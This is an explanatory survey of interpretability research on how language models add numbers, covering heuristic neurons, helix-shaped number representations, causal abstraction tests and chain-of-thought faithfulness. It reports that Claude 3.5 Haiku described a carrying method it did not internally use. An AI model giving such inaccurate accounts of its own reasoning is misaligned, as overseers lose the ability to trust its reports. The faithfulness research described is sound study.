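The researchers then plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. Besides the neuron for results between 150 and 180, they found neurons that responded to a number's range, its remainder after division, a pattern in its digits, or to two equal numbers. The problem 226 − 68 activates several of these neurons, and each makes 158 slightly more likely. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one type of heuristic. A neuron counted as a match if the problems that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with the problems that the heuristic covers.

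Two ablation experiments tested whether these labels predict what the neurons do. Switching off all the neurons of one heuristic type lowered accuracy on problems to which that heuristic applied by an average of 29 points, from a baseline of 95%, and usually lowered it less on other problems. The drop was limited because several heuristics support each answer and some neurons don't respond to every problem their heuristic covers.

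In the second experiment, the researchers used only a problem's numbers and correct answer to predict which neurons the model relied on to solve it. Switching off those neurons reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not apply to the problem. This is strong evidence that the heuristics contribute to the answers, because the researchers chose the neurons without looking at their effect on that problem.

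At least in Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers saved copies throughout training, the heuristics did not replace an earlier method. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every copy tested, starting with the earliest one that was good at arithmetic.

In a sample of 50 problems that Llama 3 8B answered correctly and 50 that it answered incorrectly, the ones it got wrong had more neurons with applicable heuristics on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. Its mistakes therefore did not come from a lack of applicable heuristics.

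Nikankin and colleagues conclude that Llama 3 8B uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers. They acknowledge that people chose which types of heuristic to look for, and that models which read one digit at a time might work differently. Column subtraction needs separate digits, but Llama 3 8B receives 226 as a single token.

### Numbers arranged on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion, even though two of their three models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, were also in the earlier study. The third was Llama 3.1 8B. They found that nine values capture most of what these models use to represent a number *a* in addition. One is proportional to *a* itself, and the other eight are

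cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A language model can represent a number using a line and circles with different periods. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The line gives the number's approximate size, the circle with period 10 gives its last digit, and the circle with period 2 shows whether it is even.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in problems such as *a* + *b*, then patched in a representation of the original number. Patching in the model's actual internal state raised the score of the original answer by as much as 8.34. A reconstruction from the nine values raised it by 7.21, and a general-purpose summary raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

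When GPT-J adds two numbers, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for those numbers to the final token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this process as the clock algorithm.

However, the researchers could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suppose that it uses the trigonometric identities, but the pizza method would also produce a helix for the sum. GPT-J got only 80.5% of the additions right, so if it uses the clock method, it does so imprecisely. On some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the general-purpose summary did better than the helix.

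The two accounts are closer than their conclusions suggest. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 8 both implements a heuristic based on remainders and is a component with period 10. The remaining dispute is whether such neurons are a loose collection or parts of a single method.

### Two paths to 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger and more widely used model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Because a single neuron often has several unrelated functions, they trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons using 30 million "features" that are easier to interpret. They traced how these features influence one another, then intervened on the original model to test their findings.

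In the two-path method for 36 + 59 described earlier, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92, which gives an estimate of the sum. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates another for sums ending in 5, which gives the last digit. Together, these give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

The last-digit path depends on a memorized table of one-digit sums, as addition does for most people. But the model does not seem to carry a 1 from the last column to the next. It does not need to carry as long as its estimate of the sum is within 5 of the true sum.

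When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described a different method, in which it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the calculation in that conversation and found the same features as before, so the model's explanation was poor evidence about its method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process.

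The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no plus sign. In a table of astronomical observations where earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, the model predicted that a period starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helped the model predict the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

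The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. Given (4 + 5) × 3, it answered 27. The features for 4 + 5 made the model more likely to write 9, but they also activated features that used 9 in the multiplication.

This kind of reuse is evidence against recall, because a model that had memorized *Polymer*'s dates could produce them without a component that also adds minutes in an astronomical table. But these examples were selected, and Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

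### August plus six is fourteen

Months allow a more systematic test of reuse. Llama 3.1 8B internally represents the names of the twelve months as points arranged in a circle. A small network trained on modular addition would find the month six months after August by moving halfway around such a circle, and Llama might be expected to do the same.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model answers questions about months, weekdays and hours, as well as ordinary sums. They found that when the model is asked which month comes six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February.

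To locate the addition, the researchers used a form of patching that changes the internal state along only a few directions. A training procedure chooses these directions so that the patch has the intended effect, such as changing August to October while keeping the number of months to add at six. Just before the neurons of layer 18, the researchers could change the month and the number of months separately. Just after those neurons, they could change the result but could no longer cleanly change the two inputs separately. The neurons in layer 18 had evidently begun to combine the inputs. The researchers could not reliably find the circle of months for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

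The researchers then patched between tasks by inserting the internal result of 6 + 8 into a question about months. They expected the model to answer "February" whatever the question was. At layer 18, the model did so about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. The method also worked at least 40% of the time for weekdays and hours.

They also patched in reverse, inserting the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum. The model then tended to answer 14, and the patch never made it more likely to name a month. Month questions with totals of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but patching their results into a sum produced different numbers. Recalling the month alone would not explain this difference. The researchers had chosen the directions for each task separately, without training on the transfers between tasks that they were testing.

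The patches also showed that the model sometimes had the correct sum in its internal state when it gave the wrong answer. For example, twenty months after October is June, because 10 + 20 = 30 and 30 − 24 = 6. The model got this question wrong, but its internal state contained the 30. For 63% of the month questions it got wrong, patching into an ordinary addition problem produced the correct total.

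Its accuracy on months fits this explanation. It was 100% when the total was 12 or less, 68% for totals from 13 to 24, and 31% for higher totals. The model often added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month, so a wrong answer about months is weak evidence that the model cannot add. The researchers did not work out how the model converts totals to months.

### How remainders and a rough size identify 14

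Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer, that perform much of the model's addition. All 28 are important for ordinary sums. By the same criterion, 25 of them are important for calculations with hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. The table shows the model's accuracy when the researchers switched off either these 28 neurons or all the others in layer 18.

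| Task | Normal | 28 neurons off | All others in layer 18 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sums | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Months (up to 12 ahead) | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays (up to 7 ahead) | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Hours (up to 24 ahead) | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |

The other 31 layers were intact throughout, so these neurons do not perform the task alone. Within layer 18, however, little else is needed. Most of the additional mistakes in ordinary sums involved two large numbers, perhaps because the researchers' criterion excluded some neurons that help with size.

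The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group computes where the sum lies on that group's circle. If the sum is 14, the group with period 2 indicates an even number, the group with period 5 a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and the group with period 10 a last digit of 4. That leaves 4, 14, 24, 34 and so on. If the groups with longer periods also indicate a number between 10 and 20, only 14 remains.

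The last digit already determines whether a number is even and its remainder after division by 5, but the shorter periods still help because the network's values are imprecise. Suppose each circle gives every candidate a score equal to the cosine of the angle between that candidate and 14, and the network adds up the scores.

| Candidate | Total for periods 2, 5 and 10 | Total for all six periods |
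|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 13 or 15 | 0.12 | 3.06 |
| 12 or 16 | 0.50 | 3.27 |
| 4 or 24 | 3.00 | 3.12 |
| 34 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| 114 | 3.00 | 6.00 |

With period 100 alone, 14 would score 1 and its neighbours would score 0.998, so a tiny error could change the answer. The short periods separate 14 from its neighbours, and the long ones separate it from 4, 24 and 34. The real network may not weight every circle equally, but it seems to use the short periods this way. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just the two neurons with period 2, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers that were odd when the correct answer was even, or even when it was odd.

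The last row of the table may explain why patching "six months after August" into an ordinary sum made the model more likely to answer 114 as well as 14. All six periods divide evenly into 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. Something else must distinguish them in ordinary sums, such as the line in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix. Questions about months never involve totals over 100, so the model may not represent the hundreds when it answers them.

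The researchers also changed the positions on the circles directly. For "four months after March", they changed them from those for 7 to those for 6, which should change July to June. This worked well on average, even though they had found the circles using only ordinary sums. But they had to make the signal ten times as strong as normal, and the method largely failed for some questions, including "three months after January". The model must therefore also use other information.

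The results for weekdays were less consistent. One experiment worked best if Monday counted as 5, and another if Saturday counted as 0, which would make Monday 2. The same neurons clearly matter for weekdays, but Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how the model numbers the days.

### The same sum in symbols, words, code and images

An algorithm for addition should not depend on the problem's format. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested three Llama models on the same calculations written as symbols, word problems and Python code. Accuracy depended on the format. Llama 3 8B got 97% of multiplications right as code, 75% as symbols and 65% as word problems.

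The researchers identified the most important neurons for each of the three formats, then selected those common to all three. Switching off these shared neurons greatly reduced performance in every format, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. When the researchers kept only the shared neurons in the later layers and left attention and the earlier layers intact, the model retained nearly all of its performance on addition and subtraction.

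They then took problems that the model solved when written as code or as word problems but got wrong when written in symbols. Copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the mistakes in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

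Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats use the same circuit in different states. The repairs don't establish this, because the successful attempt had already produced the right answer and copying its neurons may have just transferred that answer. They do show that these neurons affect the answer in the same way in different formats. It is less certain that the neurons follow the same heuristics. Only 54% of the shared neurons for addition had exactly the same set of heuristic types in all three formats, and the average across the four operations was 31%, though many of the others had overlapping sets.

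Small networks show similar reuse. *Assign and Add* (2026) found that a network's internal state just before the adding step was similar whether a problem gave two numbers directly or assigned them to variables.

The most recent study, *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, October 2026), extends the comparison to images. The researchers gave Gemma 4 12B additions and subtractions as text and as pictures of text, and found the directions in its internal state that control the answer. They then tested whether changing the state along one format's directions also changed the answer in the other format. For the same operation, these changes had only 53% of the effect of changes along the format's own directions. This rose to 91% after the researchers rotated and rescaled the changes to fit the new format. The model therefore seems to arrange numbers in much the same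 way for text and images, but along different directions.

Gemma writes a two-digit answer one digit at a time, but it needs the whole sum before it writes the first digit, because the last digits may add up to more than 9. Juan and colleagues found directions that represent the number without affecting the digit the model is about to write. When they changed 52 to 57 along these directions, the model still wrote 5 first. Across such tests, the second digit changed to the new one 78% of the time.

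Gemma may depend less on circles than Llama does. The directions most closely aligned with Fourier features accounted for 84% of the effect on answers in Llama 3.1 8B but only 23% in Gemma. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), Fourier patterns appeared in all the language models examined, but whether they separated numbers in a usable way depended on the training data, network design, tokenization and training method. Today's leading models may therefore add numbers differently from Llama, and outsiders cannot examine their internals to check.

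### Can partial rules add up to an algorithm?

Ordinary column addition also relies on narrow rules. Each entry in the table of one-digit sums, such as 6 + 9 = 15, covers only one pair of digits. Together the entries make an algorithm because they cover every pair and the method specifies how to combine them. Finding many narrow rules inside a network therefore does not show that it lacks an algorithm.

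The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku could in principle give the right answer every time, because only one number fits both if the last digit is correct and the estimate is off by less than 5. One worked example isn't enough to establish that the model is this accurate for every pair of two-digit numbers.

Llama 3 8B does not meet this standard, so strictly speaking it only approximates an algorithm. Its heuristics add to the scores of possible answers, but this does not guarantee that the correct answer scores highest. The model makes mistakes when enough heuristics apply but together add too little to the correct answer's score.

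The mechanisms described here may work for every pair of two-digit numbers and still not extend to longer ones. For two ten-digit numbers, an estimate within 5 of the sum would have to be accurate to about one part in a billion, so a last digit and a rough size would no longer be enough. Column addition avoids this problem by using the same small table for each digit. A model could do the same by writing out its work, but these mechanisms answer short sums without written steps.

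However, they are more than recall. Llama 3.1 8B uses many of the same neurons for August as for 8, and it represents a total that does not appear in its answer. This is good evidence of a general operation, though an imprecise one with a limited range. Formal criteria for when a network implements an algorithm make this judgment more exact, but they require choosing which inputs to count.

The mechanism may also explain why unusual rules cause trouble. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 suit base 10, but none of them gives the last digit of a number in base 9. A model that adds in this way would need another method for base 9 or have to convert the numbers to base 10 and back, as Wu and colleagues suggested GPT-4 might do. Llama has been found to handle months by adding in base 10 and then converting the result, and most of its mistakes come after the addition.

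## When internal evidence shows that a model runs an algorithm

Column addition uses a carry, which is 1 if the last digits add up to more than 9 and 0 otherwise. Reading the carry from a language model's internal state is not enough to show that the model adds in columns, because the carry could be readable without affecting the answer.

### Why finding a quantity does not show that the network uses it

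Researchers often look for a quantity with a probe, a small program trained to predict the quantity from the network's activations. The activations keep a lot of information about the input, so a probe can succeed even if the network never computes the quantity. In an addition problem, for example, a probe could work out the carry from the ones column using only the two last digits. A more powerful probe can do more of this computation itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be.

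In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine an extreme case in which one neuron with no outgoing connections is added to a language model. The neuron's activation is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. A probe could read the subject's gender from it perfectly, but the model would write exactly the same text as before.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about it, the system must use that information to do the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent it. A probe tests only the first condition, so researchers also need interventions.

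### Swapping the carry between two sums

Causal abstraction is a formal relation that holds when a network and an algorithm respond in the same way to matching interventions on their internal states. Testing for it takes four steps:

1. State the algorithm as a graph of variables, with arrows showing which variables determine which others. In column addition, the last digits determine the carry and the last digit of the answer. The first digits and the carry determine the rest of the answer.
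2. Map a variable, such as the carry, to a part of the network, such as one direction in its internal state at a particular layer.
3. Swap the variable's value between two inputs, in both the algorithm and the network.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs, and count how often the network and the algorithm give the same output.

In 27 + 64, the ones column is 7 + 4 = 11, so the carry is 1. The tens column is 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, and the answer is 91. In 18 + 11, the ones column is 8 + 1 = 9, so the carry is 0 and the answer is 29. If we replace the first sum's carry with the second's, the first sum's tens column becomes 2 + 6 + 0 = 8, and the algorithm's answer changes from 91 to 81.

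The researchers then do the same to the network. They run it on both sums, then repeat the first run with the part that supposedly holds the carry replaced by its counterpart from the second. If the network now answers 81, it agrees with the algorithm on this pair. Swapping in the other direction should change the second answer from 29 to 39.

This is activation patching that tests an algorithm's exact prediction. Researchers call it an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree. Causal abstraction strictly requires agreement on every pair, but researchers usually test a sample.

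A score of 50% can be meaningless. About 45% of two-digit sums involve a carry from the last column, so two randomly chosen sums have the same carry about half the time. For those pairs, the algorithm predicts that swapping the carry won't change the answer. If researchers mapped the carry to a neuron that did nothing, the swap would never change the answer, so a model that adds correctly would still agree with the algorithm on about half of the pairs.

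A single neuron rarely corresponds to one variable, so researchers use an alignment map, which converts the network's state into a new set of coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates and convert the result back. Apart from using the neurons directly, the simplest maps are rotations, which only change the directions of the axes. Distributed alignment search trains a rotation to make the swaps succeed as often as possible.

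Geiger and colleagues describe a success with this method. Researchers trained a small network to take two pairs of objects and answer yes if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The researchers found no groups of neurons that corresponded to these intermediate results, but they did find the results after rotating the network's activations.

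The search has been less successful with the carry. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, but a search using rotations did not find a carry in it. This fits the evidence that Llama adds with remainders and a rough size, though it could also mean that a rotation is too simple to find the carry.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even a perfect score may not identify a single algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or it could check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is.

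The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit, meaning every selection of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. They found 85 that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, the activations in each of these circuits were consistent with 536 different ways of assigning logical operations to its neurons.

The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched their intermediate values. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm, so the results did not single out one algorithm or one location in the network.

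Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Networks trained to compute several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

XOR is an unusually weak test because it has only four combinations of inputs. Far fewer wrong algorithms should pass a thorough test on addition, since there are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers and over 65 million ways to choose two such sums for a swap. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

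They also discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Several explanations may be equally good for predicting or controlling a network, just as two formulations of classical mechanics make the same predictions. This is reasonable for XOR, because all the algorithms give the same answers on every possible input, but less so for addition. Carrying works for numbers of any length, while combining the last digit with a rough estimate works only for short ones. If both explanations fit a model's two-digit sums, the choice between them affects what we should expect on longer sums.

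### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved a more general result in 2025. If researchers may use any reversible alignment map, however complicated, they can match any network to any algorithm for the task it performs. The theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different internal states, in every layer.
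- Every layer has states that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer on every input.

The theorem covers swaps between values that actual inputs produce, which are the swaps researchers normally test. Its conditions are fairly realistic for language models, although the third can fail in theory and few models answer every input correctly.

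The proof works because the map itself can produce the algorithm's results. Each internal state corresponds to only one input, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input, look up its carry, and put the carry in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the reverse map can look up the algorithm's new answer and put the network into a state that leads to that answer. The network only has to preserve the input and turn a final state into an output.

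The researchers also found such maps in practice, even for networks that could not do the task. They tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should name Juana as the recipient. With a flexible non-linear map, the researchers got perfect interchange intervention accuracy even from untrained models with random weights. Rotations came close to perfect accuracy only in a fully trained model.

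One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. The theorem then no longer applies, but researchers have to assume that the network stores its variables in a simple way. Geiger and colleagues knew of no large pretrained language model that had been shown to store such a variable non-linearly, although researchers had found non-linear storage in small recurrent networks. If a model stored its carry non-linearly, a search limited to linear maps could miss it.

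Another reply is to test the map on inputs that differ from its training inputs. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their non-linear map on names that were not in its training data, it did badly. It had apparently learned how to handle particular names instead of finding a general variable in the network.

### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

Simple maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (November 2026) shows how a linear map can combine a direction that distinguishes inputs with another that changes outputs. The result looks like a variable that the network uses, even though the two directions are unrelated in the network's normal operation.

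The model with the unused gender neuron, for example, also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose we describe its state with two numbers, the activation of the gender neuron and the position along the verb direction, where a negative position means singular. "The man next to the counter" might give (−1, −0.5), and "The woman next to the counter" might give (1, −0.5). The next verb should be "is" in both cases.

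Now suppose that an alignment map treats the diagonal halfway between the two directions as a single variable. Swapping this variable changes the state by

(*r* · (*h*ₛ − *h*ᵦ)) *w*

Here *h*ᵦ is the state being changed and *h*ₛ is the state that supplies the new value. The map reads the difference between them along *r* and writes it along *w*. For a rotation, *r* and *w* are the same direction, in this case (1/√2, 1/√2).

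The woman's state differs from the man's by (2, 0), which has a component of √2 along the diagonal. Adding that component to the man's state adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 0.5). The second number is now positive, so the model writes "The man next to the counter are". The swap makes gender seem to control the verb, although the model never uses the gender neuron and the two original states had the same position along the verb direction.

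General linear maps are more flexible than rotations, because they can read along one direction, write along another, and amplify the signal. Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates two kinds of input clearly enough and another controls the output. A rotation can also work, but under stricter conditions, because it can't amplify a small difference.

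This can also happen in real models without an extra neuron. The researchers trained swaps that made the subject's gender affect whether Pythia-1B preferred a singular or plural verb. In Llama 3.1 8B, they made a review's topic, food or entertainment, control whether the model called the review positive or negative. On average, the swap made the intended label 37 times more likely relative to the other. The swap worked on words absent from the map's training data, so testing on new words of the same kind does not reliably expose a false variable.

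A carry in addition is a plausible hypothesis, whereas nobody would propose that gender determines the number of an English verb. The researchers therefore returned to Llama 3.1 8B with a slightly more flexible map, a rotation followed by a linear change to two of the new coordinates. They trained it on 34,400 pairs of sums and tested it on 1,000 new ones. The map made the swaps work where a rotation alone had failed, which by the usual standard meant they had found the carry.

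Three further checks suggest that they had not:

- They removed the two dimensions that supposedly held the carry from layer 20. Llama's accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.
- They trained new maps to make the carry change the answer by amounts other than 10. This worked at least 96.6% of the time for every amount from 1 to 9. With an amount of 7, for example, replacing the carry of 1 in 27 + 64 with a 0 should change 91 to 84, which makes no sense in column addition.
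- They examined the two dimensions and found that sums with and without a carry differed along one direction, while the answer changed along another at right angles to it. When they repeated the analysis on ordinary agreement between subjects and verbs, the two directions could line up.

The second check is the most persuasive, because a method that finds a carry worth 7 as readily as one worth 10 gives little reason to believe that the model uses either. The removal experiment is less conclusive on its own, since other parts of the network may have compensated. Sutter, Yao and colleagues leave open the possibility that Llama has a carry, which it might store in a form that their map could not find.

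Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues raised similar doubts before this paper, showing in 2024 that patching can send a signal through a normally inactive route. Other researchers replied that using such a route doesn't necessarily make an intervention misleading. In the newer examples, the direction that changes the output may already be active in normal use, so checking for inactive routes would not be enough.

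### Predicting new versions of a task

In response to the theorem, Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some map matches the two, because the map lets researchers control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they do not think every such match explains the network's behaviour, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in situations the researchers have not tested.

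Their example is a child who is shown two shapes and two faces and has to say whether the pairs are alike, as in the task given to the small network. Suppose we say she succeeds by checking each pair and comparing the results. If she can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we should expect her to succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, our explanation was probably too general.

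The same requirement applies to language models. Geiger and colleagues cite research in which using linear maps to find models' internal variables helped predict how well the models would do on altered tasks. One task was to judge whether a price fell within a given range, and an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira instead of dollars. The currency doesn't affect the comparison, so a model with a general method should handle both.

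This requirement would rule out many contrived maps, since a lookup table has no entries for unfamiliar inputs. It also gives a reason to prefer simple maps without assuming they are always right, because a variable in a form the network uses is more likely to keep working when the input changes.

However, a model that fails on a new version may still have the algorithm. It may be unable to convert the new input into a form the algorithm can use, or to convert the result into an answer. For example, Llama 3.1 8B often has the correct total in its internal state when it names the wrong month. Researchers therefore need to check the internal variables on the new version as well as the final answers.

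Suppose a network behaves like a simple algorithm on every input except one, where it makes a mistake. Strictly, it implements a more complicated algorithm with an exception. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simple algorithm may still be the better explanation, because it is likely to be more useful for prediction. A list of exceptions records past mistakes but doesn't help predict new ones. If the mistakes follow a pattern, though, a set of heuristics that accounts for the pattern may predict the network's behavior better than either algorithm.

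### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, March 2026) proposes a way to test whether two networks use the same method without first describing that method. Sun and Toneva start by making variants of each network, changing parts that do not affect its performance on the task, which should leave its method intact.

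The researchers then measure how well a linear transformation can convert one network's internal states into another's. If two networks use different methods, each should resemble its own variants more than it resembles the other network. If they use the same method, the other network should be the closer match about half the time. The score is near 1 when the researchers can't tell the networks apart by this measure, and near 0 when they always can.

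The researchers first tried this on networks they had built by hand, so they knew which method each one used. The networks decided whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. There were six methods, four based on sorting and two on counting, and the researchers made 100 variants of each. Networks with the same method had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected how closely related the methods were.

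They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier studies had found that models within each family use similar circuits, but that the circuits differ between the two families. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, which the researchers could not fully explain.

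The method could help show whether a model carries digits when it adds. Researchers could build a network that adds column by column and compare a language model with it. But a high score would be only as reliable as the step that makes the variants, which requires knowing which parts of a network matter for the task. Méloux and colleagues found that the question of which parts matter can have many answers. The comparison also assumes that a linear transformation can relate the states of networks that use the same algorithm.

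### What would justify the claim that a model carries

In their October 2026 survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues grade the evidence that a feature inside a network has a mechanistic role. They count activity at the right time alone as weak evidence, and a targeted intervention that has the predicted effect as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence requires controls and tests of other routes through which the intervention might have worked.

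For the claim that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying, a convincing case would combine several results:

- **Swaps.** Exchanging the carry between sums changes the answer by 10 in the right direction, using a simple map. The same map also works on kinds of problem that were not used to train it, such as word problems.
- **Controls.** The same search fails when researchers look for a carry worth 7, or for any carry in a network with random weights.
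- **Removal.** Without the part that holds the carry, the model gets sums that need a carry wrong much more often, but still gets most other sums right.
- **Rival algorithms.** The model's behaviour fits carrying better than it fits the alternatives, especially where they make different predictions.

The model's mistakes could help with the last of these. If it carries but sometimes drops the carry, some answers should be 10 too low, only on sums that need a carry. If it sometimes adds a carry by mistake, some answers should be 10 too high, only on sums that don't need one. A model that combines the last digit with a poor estimate could be 10 too high or too low on either kind of sum. Researchers could also check whether the internal carry is wrong on exactly the sums the model gets wrong. If it is, that would meet Geiger and colleagues' condition that a representation can be mistaken.

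No single result here is decisive. For example, a model that carries digits might still fail word problems because it misreads them. But a false variable like the one in Llama would be unlikely to pass all of these tests.

By this standard, the evidence that Llama 3.1 8B calculates 8 + 6 = 14 when asked for the month six months after August is much stronger than the evidence that it carries when adding. Feucht and colleagues also chose the directions they patched by training, so the patching results alone would be open to the same doubts. But the patches also worked on transfers between tasks that were not part of the training, and the ablations greatly reduced accuracy. These results support the claim that Llama computes a total, which is weaker than the claim that it uses a particular algorithm to do so.

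Researchers who claim that a model runs an algorithm also need to state which inputs the claim covers. Swapping internal activations between two-digit sums can show only how the model adds two-digit numbers. To show that it has the general procedure, researchers would need to find where the model represents the carry from each column of longer sums and show that this carry affects the next column.

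## Whether the written chain of thought does the computing

A model that does not represent carries internally can still do column addition by writing the carries down. It can write "7 + 4 = 11, carry 1" and read the 1 back when it adds the next column. A model could therefore use its chain of thought to carry out an algorithm that it never runs in a single pass. But it might also reach its answer in some other way, and write the steps because worked solutions in its training text usually have them.

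### Written steps as working memory

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) includes one type of problem equivalent to asking for 3*y* − 79 when *x* = 51 and *y* = 2*x* − 21. The solver needs 2 × 51 = 102, 102 − 21 = 81, 3 × 81 = 243 and 243 − 79 = 164, in that order, because each step after the first uses the previous result.

If a model first computes an intermediate result, such as 81, in layer 40, only later layers can use it in the same pass. But once the model writes "81", every layer can use it for the next step, starting with the next token.

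Correct steps followed by a correct answer are weak evidence that the model used the steps. It may have derived the answer from them, or it may have produced both separately from the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described carrying a 1 when its internal features showed a different method. Researchers therefore change the written steps and check whether the answer changes too.

| Intervention | What it tests |
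|---|---|
| Stop the reasoning early and ask for the answer | Whether the model needed the remaining steps |
| Delete steps from finished reasoning | Whether the model needs to read them to answer |
| Alter a step, for example by changing a number | Whether the answer depends on what the step says |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | Whether the exact wording carries hidden information |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | Whether extra computation is enough without content |
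| Train a model on wrong reasoning | Whether a model needs meaningful steps to learn the task |
| Give one model's reasoning to another | Whether the benefit lies in the text or in the model that wrote it |

Several of these tests go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which found little evidence that the wording of a chain carries hidden information. If the steps after some point in a chain can be replaced with dots without changing the answer, they may be easy enough for the model to do without writing, and it may still have relied on them when it did write them. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) counts such steps as unfaithful, which may read too much into the unchanged answer.

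### Dots in place of steps

The early commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with a row of dots before the answer than when they answered immediately. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a network can nevertheless learn to use the dots.

In the main task, 3SUM, the network must decide whether a list contains three entries whose digits in each position add up to a number ending in 0. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three entries qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in 0. On lists of twelve three-digit entries, a network with only 34 million weights got every answer right when dots came before the answer. Without dots it got 66% right, which is close to guessing.

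The network needed special training to compute with the dots. Its training data mixed rows of dots with worked examples that added every pair of entries independently, so that the network could add one pair at each dot. Networks trained on dots alone did no better than networks without dots. Worked examples in which each step depended on earlier results generally did not help either.

This fits the theory. Dots give a network more places to calculate in parallel, but they do not feed results from later layers back to the first layer. A network with dots can still solve only highly parallelizable problems, a class called TC⁰, while a network that writes out long enough reasoning can solve problems outside that class.

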